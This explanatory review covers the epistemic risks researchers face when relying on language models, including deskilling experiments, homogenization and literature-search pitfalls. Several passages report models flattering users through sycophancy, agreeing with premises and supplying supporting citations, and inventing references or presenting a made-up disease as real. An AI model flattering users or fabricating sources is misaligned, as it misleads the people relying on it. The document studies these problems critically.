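# Epistemic risks of relying on language models for research, for individuals and for collective decisions

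## What it means to rely on a language model for research

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a question, a draft or a set of instructions by writing text one word or word-fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Researchers use these programs to find and summarize papers, test ideas, write code and prose, and sometimes reach a view on matters they have not studied themselves. This use carries *epistemic risk*, the risk that a practice leaves people with less accurate beliefs, misplaced confidence or a weaker ability to reason.

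Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, define epistemic risk narrowly, as risk that arises from holding incorrect beliefs. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, use the term more broadly, for risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. A definition close to the broader one is needed for research, because a researcher can get only true beliefs from a model and still be worse off.

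### How developers train the models

Training usually runs in three stages. In the first, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. For a text of words x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the procedure minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that occurred.

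That penalty favors truth only indirectly, because a model that has captured many facts about the world is better at predicting text about it. This works very well for well-documented subjects. When the training text covers a subject rarely or inaccurately, the most likely continuation may be false. References to obscure articles are a familiar example. The training text contains millions of references, so the model easily reproduces their form (surnames, a year, a plausible title), but the particular reference a user needs may appear in that text only once.

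A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a stage in which people compare replies and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies score highly. This makes the replies more useful and often more accurate, but raters can reward only what they notice. They may prefer a confident, well-organized reply that contains a mistake to a hesitant correct one, or a reply that matches their opinion to one that disputes it. Training on such ratings is one source of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes or seems to want.

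The last stage rewards correct answers to checkable problems. The developer gives the model problems in fields such as mathematics or programming and lets it produce many long attempts. A program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Much of the recent progress on hard technical problems comes from this stage. But the method needs a way to check answers, and many research questions lack one, such as whether a literature review is fair or whether a policy will work in a country that has never tried it. These questions have *weak feedback*, meaning that checking their answers is slow, difficult or impossible. Questions about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, are an extreme case, because the event has no close precedent and its outcome will arrive too late to guide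 preparation for it. A model may still do well on questions with weak feedback, because some of what it learns on checkable problems carries over, but neither the developer nor the user has a good way to find out whether it does.

The prose is equally fluent in all these cases. Fluency is at least a weak sign that a human author has spent time with the subject, but it is hardly a sign of that when a language model wrote the text.

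### False beliefs, unearned confidence and lost abilities

The most obvious harm is coming to believe something false. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery, describes "Bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in preprints credited to a nonexistent researcher. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all presented it as real, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Those researchers showed *overreliance*, which is accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants. Because accuracy varies, accepting output equally often can be overreliance on one kind of question and reasonable on another, and it can become reasonable as models improve.

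People can have unearned confidence in true beliefs as easily as in false ones. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how this might happen. A model's output helps cause a person to adopt a belief, and the person then reasons from it or acts on it. In time, the belief becomes integrated with their other beliefs and guides them in new contexts, where it feels like their own. In one example, a person asks for an outline of Kant's ethics, gets a polished and authoritative account, and gradually comes to endorse the theory without having thought it through. The theory may even be correct, but the person could not defend it against a good objection. They may not realize this, because they can depend on the model even when they feel they made up their own mind. The account is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

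Losing an ability is a separate risk that starts with *cognitive offloading*, which means giving a mental task to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself. Saving passwords on a computer is a common and mostly harmless example. Guingrich and colleagues point out that habitually relying on a tool can weaken the underlying ability until the person cannot do the task without it. This is called *deskilling*, a term that also covers never acquiring an ability because a tool does the work that would exercise it.

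Relying on a model can cause deskilling even when its answers are correct. Suppose a doctoral student in epidemiology has to adjust her results for patients who dropped out of a study. She asks a model, which gives her the right method and working code. She does the same for her next four papers, and all five are sound. In the sixth study, patients dropped out because of the outcome she is measuring, so the usual adjustment fails. She asks for it anyway because she has never worked out why it works or when, and the code runs without errors. She held no false beliefs about her results in the first five papers. She need not have been overconfident either, since she may have known that she did not understand the method. Researchers have begun to run experiments to measure how large such losses are and who is affected.

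All three harms can affect one person working alone, but others appear only across a group. *Homogenization* is the narrowing of ideas, wording or topics when many people use the same or similar models. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several people or models share, which makes their agreement weak evidence. Guingrich and colleagues note that most users talk to one of very few models, so a single update by a developer could shift the beliefs of a large population in one direction.

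Relying on a language model can make each person more accurate while making the group less accurate. If five reviewers each judge a certain kind of claim correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead defer to the same model, which is right 90% of the time, each reviewer becomes more accurate but the panel's accuracy falls to 90%. This calculation assumes full independence before and full deference after. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors of models and their users are correlated.

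### How many researchers use the models, and for what

Using language models for research is now ordinary in most fields. In the broadest recent survey, Oxford University Press questioned more than 2,600 researchers around the world. Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 68% of them use chatbots on the open web for their research. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that about 35% of respondents in science, technology and medicine use AI tools frequently, and about the same share in the social sciences, compared with 18% in the arts and humanities, where another 35% never use them.

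Surveys of narrower groups give higher figures. According to PolicyViz (2026), 84% of 322 members of a US association for public policy research had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and a third used one daily. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey run in February and March of that year, found that 81% of quantitative social scientists had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used coding agents, programs that write and run an analysis on their own. Anthropic recruited its 1,260 respondents by offering access to its own product, which probably attracted people curious about AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used some form of AI every day, counting specialized scientific models as well as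 chatbots.

Researchers use language models mostly for reading and writing, with code close behind in quantitative fields. In the Oxford survey, the most common uses were discovering existing research (55%), summarizing it (46%) and editing the write-up (45%). Among the social scientists in Anthropic's survey who used AI but not coding agents, 77% had it write code, while only a third of all AI users had used it to draft prose. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

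The same messages show that scientists also use the model when choosing what to study. According to OpenAI's web summary, *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of these scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate, whereas those with a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked for refinement or criticism. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. Everyone in the sample had enrolled in the plan, so it cannot show how common these practices are among scientists in general.

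Heaton reports that only 20% of the Oxford respondents say they trust AI-generated outputs, only 26% find AI-generated literature summaries accurate, and 80% say they always cross-check. Overreliance should be rare if they do, but cross-checking is hard to measure by asking researchers, because they know they ought to do it. If the figures for summary use and perceived accuracy cover the same respondents, at least a fifth of them summarize papers with tools whose summaries they do not consider accurate.

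Researchers also seem to suspect that the individual and collective effects differ. In Anthropic's survey, 70% were more optimistic about AI's effect on producing publishable papers than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole.

### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett explained why the two might diverge. Much of the later debate starts from this article. They read recent publications on what AI could do for science, covering predictive models as well as language models, and sorted the hopes they found into four roles. An Oracle would search and digest the literature and suggest hypotheses. A Surrogate would stand in for data that are costly to collect, including data from human participants. A Quant would analyse datasets too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter would judge papers and proposals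 in peer review. In each role, the hope is that AI would increase output and reduce human bias.

Messeri and Crockett's argument depends on how people come to trust AI tools. No scientist can master everything relevant to their work, so each relies on what others know. This reliance is known to make people mistake understanding they have access to for their own. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had no basis for doing so. Other studies found similar inflation in people who had searched the internet for explanations and in students who had answered test questions with AI assistance. A researcher who treats an AI tool as a colleague could make the same mistake. Researchers are also likely to place a lot of trust in these tools, since experiments have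 found that people trust AI more when a task seems objective, when it is difficult and when their workload is heavy, and these conditions are common in research.

Messeri and Crockett describe three resulting illusions:

- The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A scientist builds a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and concludes that she understands it, although an accurate predictive model may bear little relation to the process that generated the data.
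- The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. Its members believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring the ones that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint. In fact it carries those of its training data and its developers.

The illusions of breadth and objectivity hide what the article calls scientific monocultures, in which one way of producing knowledge crowds out the rest. Like a field planted with a single crop, a scientific monoculture is more efficient but more vulnerable. Even without AI, when social scientists moved their studies online, self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easy to run there. On this account, neither more sophisticated models nor competent users would remove the danger, because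 researchers will drift towards the kind of question a tool makes easy to answer, even when every answer is right.

This argument is theoretical, though experiments support parts of it. The experiments on inflated self-knowledge did not involve scientists working with language models, and Messeri and Crockett grant that the illusion of explanatory depth long predates AI and that scientists tend to rush towards any new method. A sceptic could add that fields have survived such rushes before. Messeri and Crockett answer that AI is spreading through many sciences at once and comes with a reputation as a superhuman collaborator, which makes the narrowing harder to see. The survey evidence so far is mixed. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed report a shift towards safer questions, which fits the monoculture argument, but also more insights from across fields.

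### Three mechanisms of collective decline

Yang and 29 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, extend the concern from science to society at large. They name three mechanisms by which AI can degrade collective reasoning. One is persuasion and manipulation, which includes both deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation or radicalization, and unintended harm. Sycophancy is one of the unintended harms, and the part of this mechanism that a researcher is most likely to encounter.

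Another is cognitive offloading, which they consider qualitatively different with AI than with earlier technologies. The claim is plausible because a pocket calculator does only the arithmetic, while a language model can also take over deciding what to calculate and what the result means.

The remaining mechanism is feedback loops, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems. People absorb ideas and phrasing from models, later models learn from what those people write, and both end up drawing on a narrower range. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a version that involves hardly any people, in which one AI system reports news and others absorb and spread it. The invented disease spread through a short loop of this kind, from preprints to chatbots to researchers.

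Yang and colleagues treat homogenization as something that feedback loops already cause, and cognitive decline as a risk. They also hold that AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Their most distinctive claim is that the mechanisms probably amplify one another, which would make the combined risk larger than separate studies of each would suggest. For example, an economist might describe a hunch to a model and get an encouraging reply. If she has relied on such tools to do her reading for some years, she may not know the older work that refuted the idea, and so may write it up. Search tools could then retrieve her paper for the next economist with the same hunch, who would get a citation as well as encouragement.

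## Choosing which work to hand over

How much work a researcher should hand over depends partly on how much skill people lose, or fail to gain, when a tool does their work. Most experiments measuring this used simple tasks over short periods.

### How handing over a task can weaken a skill

Yao (2026) models the mechanism mathematically in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. A learner's unaided skill is z = L(e, a), where e is the effort she puts into practice and a is how much AI she uses. More effort produces more skill, and AI makes a given amount of effort more productive. But a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI she uses (L(0, a) = 0), and AI also lets her finish the task without effort. Two people can therefore hand in equally good work and differ widely in what they could do alone.

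*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychologists' work on "desirable difficulties". These are parts of practice that feel like obstacles but make learning last, such as recalling material and correcting one's own errors. When a model takes over these parts, the user loses the learning along with the inconvenience. For example, the doctoral student in epidemiology who got a working adjustment for each of five papers never had to work out why an incorrect adjustment failed.

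Handing over work might also make people give up sooner when they work alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons. Someone used to getting an answer in seconds may start to feel that unaided work takes too long, which makes handing over the next task more attractive. Someone who seldom works through a hard problem also has little chance to learn what she is capable of. Liu and colleagues tested whether people persist less, but did not test these explanations.

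### Performance after the model is gone

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 paid online participants in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

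People solved more problems than the control group while they had the assistant but fewer once it was gone, and the same happened in both later experiments.

| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Solved unaided (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2 | Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
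| 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost more of its weakest members before the comparison.

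In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the two groups then lost similar shares of participants. They also gave the controls a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups experienced a change. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and a gap of 6 points means roughly one more unsolved problem for every six people. The effect is small, but it followed a session of about 15 minutes.

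The evidence on persistence is less consistent. The difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance in the second experiment but clear in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. No experiment gave participants a stake in the answers, and someone who skips a fraction problem for a flat fee might still work all week on a proof she cares about. The tests also came immediately after participants lost the assistant, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

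### Direct answers and hints

How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had it. At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. The 61% who had taken direct answers solved 65% of the later problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and skipped 5%.

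However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each use. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems would not reveal much about ability on hard ones. The remaining 12% of the AI group reported not using the assistant at all, which gave them much the same practice as the controls, yet they solved 89% of the problems against the controls' 77%. There were only 37 of them, so chance may play a part, but otherwise the difference must come mostly from what kind of person declines help.

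A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan reviews, avoids this difficulty because the researchers assigned the type of help at random. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose GPT-4 tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. This is the best evidence that hints are safer than answers, though avoiding a loss is a modest result given how much better these students did in practice.

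The contrast looks similar among working programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 of them, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an assistant able to write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and appeared at every level of experience. According to Shen and Tamkin, it arose because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

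Screen recordings showed people using the assistant in several ways. Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Four people who wrote code and repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair it did worst. They scored 24% and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. Handing over the debugging neither saved them time nor taught them the library, though it might look like a sensible compromise. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, and again people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

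When people ask for help may matter as well as what they ask for. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults with university degrees put six objects in order according to five logical rules. In the middle phase of the experiment, some participants could give up a small part of a point to learn the correct position of one object. This deduction was smaller for one group than for another, and no one could get help in the final phase. Almost everyone improved with practice. All groups were equally accurate in the final phase, but the group with the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who were never offered help.

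Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's change in skill from speed and accuracy together. The share of time people spent working alone before their first request predicted this change, but the number of requests did not. For an otherwise average person, one more minute alone out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter solving times. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true relationship could be close to zero, and people who wait before asking may simply be more motivated. On its own, the result is weak evidence that making an attempt before asking preserves the practice.

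### People who gain skill

Using AI can improve how people later perform without it. Fan describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant. Participants who had access later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group when working without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses another randomized trial, in which law students who used AI early in a legal assignment did better in its later stages, even without AI.

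Yao looked for such gains over years instead of hours. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from a pattern of more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. He then compared users who had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI with users who had not.

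Among users who had not reached these finals, those who showed the pattern more strongly progressed more slowly, by about 18 rating points per standard deviation, compared with an average gain of 300 across all users. Among finalists there was no clear relationship. At one of the contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, Yao found the opposite relationship among finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern were on teams that solved about 0.16 more problems, on an average of 4.8.

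Yao suggests that some programmers use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI let through mainly the second group. This would explain both results, but there are reasons to doubt it. The pattern did not strengthen abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first attempt. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, who may protect them from bad habits. The positive result rests on 67 contestants and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance unless one compares them with older cohorts. The study makes it plausible, but does not establish, that ambitious people gain skill from AI over several years.

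Prior knowledge may determine who gains from using AI and who loses. Yao summarizes an experiment in which Autor and colleagues had patent lawyers draft documents with and without AI over three months. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that raters would judge the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. In a later task without it, the senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group, but the juniors who had used it did not on average. These juniors were more likely than the control group to score either well or poorly, so some may have learned faster while others relied on AI instead of learning.

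If that is right, a researcher gets the most lasting benefit from AI in the subjects she already knows. She is probably more tempted to use it in subjects she doesn't know, because working without it there is slow and unpleasant.

### Expert researchers

None of these experiments followed working scientists. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth argues that direct evidence about them does not exist and probably never will, because nobody could randomly assign some established scientists to write their own grant applications for a decade and others not to. He focuses on writing, which he regards as a way of thinking, but the same obstacle applies to most research skills.

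*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on experts. It covers doctors who search the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at hospitals that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the video image. The software takes over part of an expert's job, though it is not a language model. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

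The study was observational and compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so a change in the kind of patient, a seasonal effect or some other trend could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with such software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before that period and 27.2% after it, which was not a significant difference. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times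 the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure was 0.69, so a loss of that size is unlikely here, although the two studies counted different growths. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, but showed no clear loss or gain afterwards.

Both results could be correct. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away altogether, while Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided procedures by doctors who still used it for other patients. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, which would reassure someone planning to stop using AI. But a researcher who uses a language model on most days is in the same position as the doctors in the Budzyń study, and she would be at her weakest when she has to do without it or overrule it.

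The experiments on students and lay people apply more directly to experts when they are learning something new. Fan separates skills a person has already formed from skills that are still forming, and one person can have both. A professor of political science may be an expert on elections but a beginner in the text-analysis method she wants to use next month. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were in a similar position. Many had years of experience, but it did not protect them when they used a library that was new to them.

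The size of the effects over a career is harder to judge. Experts care about their results, which probably makes them more persistent than people solving fractions for a flat fee. Some of what people learn with AI also stays with them. Yao cites earlier research in which call-center workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. But researchers may hand over the same task for years, and losses in students have lasted beyond the session. In a trial of 120 people that Fan reviews, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

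There is better evidence for the danger of never acquiring a skill than for the danger of losing one. Randomized trials have repeatedly found that people fail to acquire skills, both in school mathematics and in professional programming. The evidence that experts lose established skills is mainly one observational study, which a later trial did not confirm. An expert can probably hand over routine work in her own specialty for some time without much harm. A doctoral student has more to lose because many of her skills are still forming, and so does an established researcher who changes methods.

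### Sorting tasks before starting

It is difficult for a researcher to keep the useful struggling for herself and hand over the rest, and Requarth's essay in The Transmitter gives a good reason why. When a page of a grant proposal isn't working, the writer may be tired, lack the right word or have a gap in the argument, and all three feel alike until the gap becomes apparent. People also tend to prefer easier kinds of practice even when harder ones teach them more. So it is better to decide in advance what to hand over, for a type of task, than in the middle of a frustrating afternoon. A researcher can decide most cases by asking three questions in order.

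1. Will she need the skill later? She will if she must sometimes work without a model, if other skills depend on this one, or if she will have to supervise a model doing the task. It often helps to divide the task first. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because a single query can correct a mistake in syntax, but they tested the ability to read code and find errors, which a person needs for checking a model's work. A researcher might reasonably stop memorizing commands and keep practising how to trace a wrong result to its cause.

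2. Can she judge the result without the skill? Reformatting a bibliography takes no special ability to check. A program that cleans data can be run on a small file for which she knows the right output. In such cases, if she does not need the skill for anything else, she can hand over the whole task. If she could recognize a bad result only by having the skill, she either needs the skill after all or needs a colleague who has it. A translation from a language she cannot read is an example.

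3. Can she attempt the task first? If she needs the skill and knows enough to begin, she should write down an answer, a plan or a diagnosis before opening the model, and then ask for criticism or a hint. If she knows too little to begin, she can ask for an explanation or a worked example of a different problem, and then do her own.

The advice to attempt a task first has some experimental support beyond the logic puzzles. Requarth describes how researchers at Harvard reduced overreliance with versions of a decision aid that made people either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for the suggestion to appear. People most disliked the versions that worked best, so the habit may feel unnatural, and researchers may need to adopt it without waiting for developers to build it in. Requarth wants laboratories and departments to make it a norm, especially during training.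 His department voted to prohibit AI for thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing that it could not enforce the rule.

But more struggle is not always better. Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback in a semester-long trial of 329 students, which Fan also reviews. Students given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners given only the prompts often could not act on them. Someone new to a field may learn more from 20 minutes with a good explanation than from two hours of guessing, provided she then applies it without help.

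The questions lead to different answers for different parts of the epidemiology student's job. She can hand over the code that draws her figures, because she can see whether a figure matches the data. She needs to understand the adjustment for missing patients, because she will use it throughout her career and the code runs without errors even when the method is wrong. So she should write down why patients might have dropped out, and which method that calls for, before she asks the model. Once she has done this correctly several times, she can hand over the routine cases and do an occasional one alone to check that she still can. Nobody has established how often she needs to do this. She should not decide it from her impression of how the assisted work is going, because Wu and colleagues found that people's performance with help overestimated how well they later did without it.

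Choosing what to study is a less obvious case, and many scientists already use ChatGPT for it. A researcher will need the skill of recognizing a promising question for as long as she does research. Without it, she cannot easily judge the model's proposals, since years may pass before anyone knows whether a question was worth asking. But she can nearly always make a first attempt herself, and writing down five questions before asking the model for more takes less than an hour.

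## Searching and reading the literature

*Quo Vadis?* lists ChatGPT Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and SciSpace among the assistants that scientists use to find out what others have written about a question. A typical tool turns the question into search queries, retrieves papers and web pages, picks out passages that look relevant and writes an answer with links. A chatbot without web search skips the first three steps and writes from what it learned in training. Both can make errors, which get harder to notice as the researcher moves from single references to an overall picture of the field.

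### References that do not exist

Some references invented by models have appeared in journals, and a few have appeared in policy documents. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) came after the same team's audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive, which flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were suspect. The suspect references combined a plausible title and authors with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A link to a real article is therefore little evidence that a reference is genuine unless the title and authors also match.

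An audit of published papers cannot show which models invent references or how often. For the 2026 study, the team gave 26 models passages of biomedical text, asked for references to support them, and checked whether the papers existed and whether the details were right. They concluded that models are still unreliable at providing references. They distinguished inventing a reference from declining to give one and from naming a real paper with wrong details. When a model declines, the researcher loses some time but doesn't acquire a false belief. Wrong details are mostly a nuisance, though a badly garbled title can make a real paper look invented.

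The test resembles the common bad habit of writing a claim first and then asking a model for something to cite. Even if the model supplies a real paper, the writer did not learn the claim from it and may not know whether the paper supports it.

Web search should make invented citations rarer, since a tool that has just retrieved a paper can copy its title and authors. But the paper may not support the sentence that cites it. For example, a tool might write that meditation prevents relapse in people with depression and link to a trial that measured only their mood after eight weeks. Checking that the trial exists takes under a minute, but finding the mismatch requires reading part of it and knowing that mood and relapse are different outcomes. The simplest safe rule is to cite a paper only after reading at least the passage that the claim depends on.

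### Papers that the search missed

Checking every reference in an answer will not reveal a paper that the tool left out. Suppose 12 of 20 trials of a treatment found a benefit and 8 did not. If a search misses five trials at random, it will probably leave a similar ratio, such as 9 to 6. If it misses five of the trials that found no benefit, the ratio becomes 12 to 3, and the treatment looks much better than it is, even though every reference is real and every summary may be accurate.

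Searches tend to miss particular kinds of papers. A tool may be unable to open paywalled articles, and it can easily overlook work that is in another language or uses an older name for the same idea. The wording of the question also affects the results. The writer Ben Stolovitz, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), reports that models reliably find primary sources he has missed, but that ChatGPT readily agrees with any premise he gives it "and brings citations". A comment that Willison (2024) posted makes nearly the opposite complaint, that models only repeat accepted beliefs and give the impression that there is nothing left to explore.

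These are individual impressions, and the older one concerns models that are long out of date, but both could be right. An open question is likely to lead to the mainstream view because most of the available text expresses it. A question that assumes an answer steers the search towards support for that answer. Someone who wants to know whether remote work lowers productivity should therefore search separately for evidence that it does, evidence that it does not, and evidence that the question is badly posed.

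A researcher can also estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose she knows of ten relevant papers from a colleague's reading list, and the tool finds seven of them without having seen the list. That suggests it finds about 70% of the relevant literature. If it returned 35 relevant papers in all, then there are probably about 35 / 0.7 = 50 relevant papers, of which it missed 15. The true number missing is probably higher, because colleagues tend to recommend well-known papers, which are usually easier to find than the rest. She can find some of the missing papers by following the references in a few central papers and looking up later work that cites them.

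### Reading a summary instead of the paper

A summary has to leave out most of a paper, and qualifications are easy to lose. "Among patients at one hospital, longer screen time went with more severe symptoms" can become "screen time causes the condition", which is shorter and clearer but isn't supported by the finding. Training on human ratings may encourage such errors, since raters seldom have the original paper to check the summary against.

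An accurate summary can also mislead if it repeats a conclusion that the paper's evidence doesn't support. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which its journal later retracted, describes 250 people with dark circles around the eyes at one Indian hospital. Average daily screen time was 3.1 hours among mild cases and 6.6 hours among severe ones. There were only 11 severe cases, and every participant had the condition, so the study could not show that screens cause it. The paper nevertheless concludes that prolonged screen time contributes to the condition's development and severity. An accurate summary of the full text would repeat that conclusion, while a summary of the abstract would not mention screen time.

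It helps to ask the tool for details that summaries tend to drop, such as who took part, what the researchers compared and how large the difference was. These would make a careful reader suspicious of the claim about screens. She should read the methods and results herself for the few papers that an argument depends on.

### Learning from summaries and from web search

Even accurate summaries may teach people less than searching would. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun propose that this is because of the format. People who use a search engine have to choose among links, read several pages and work out how they fit together. When a model does this work for them, they end up with shallower knowledge, even if the core facts are the same.

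Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments, online and in the laboratory, with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic using either a model or web search, then wrote advice for a friend and rated how much they had learned. Those who used a model reported shallower knowledge, were less invested and wrote less informative advice. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, some experiments gave both groups identical facts. This is the most useful part of the design because a poor answer from the model cannot explain the whole difference.

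*New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice from model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

However, written advice measures knowledge only indirectly, since people may know more than they bother to write. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants received the same pay however good their advice was. A researcher who must defend her literature review before a committee has more reason to question a summary and follow its links. The experiments also compared using only a model with using only web search, whereas many researchers use a model to find papers and then read them.

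The evidence from education is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people researching online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine, but engaged less deeply with the material. It also describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged than a control group, but then did worse on a test. By contrast, *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate using language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. The gains in autonomy were smaller and less certain, and no study has yet followed learners for long.

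These results need not conflict. Students in a course usually have set readings, exercises and tests, so they still have to do something with a model's explanations. A researcher reading alone has no such structure unless she creates it. She could read three or four papers before asking a model for a summary of the field, or write her own account of how the papers disagree and compare it with the model's. This is worth the time in a field she will work in for years, but a summary and a look at the main sources will usually do for a neighbouring field that takes up one paragraph of her introduction.

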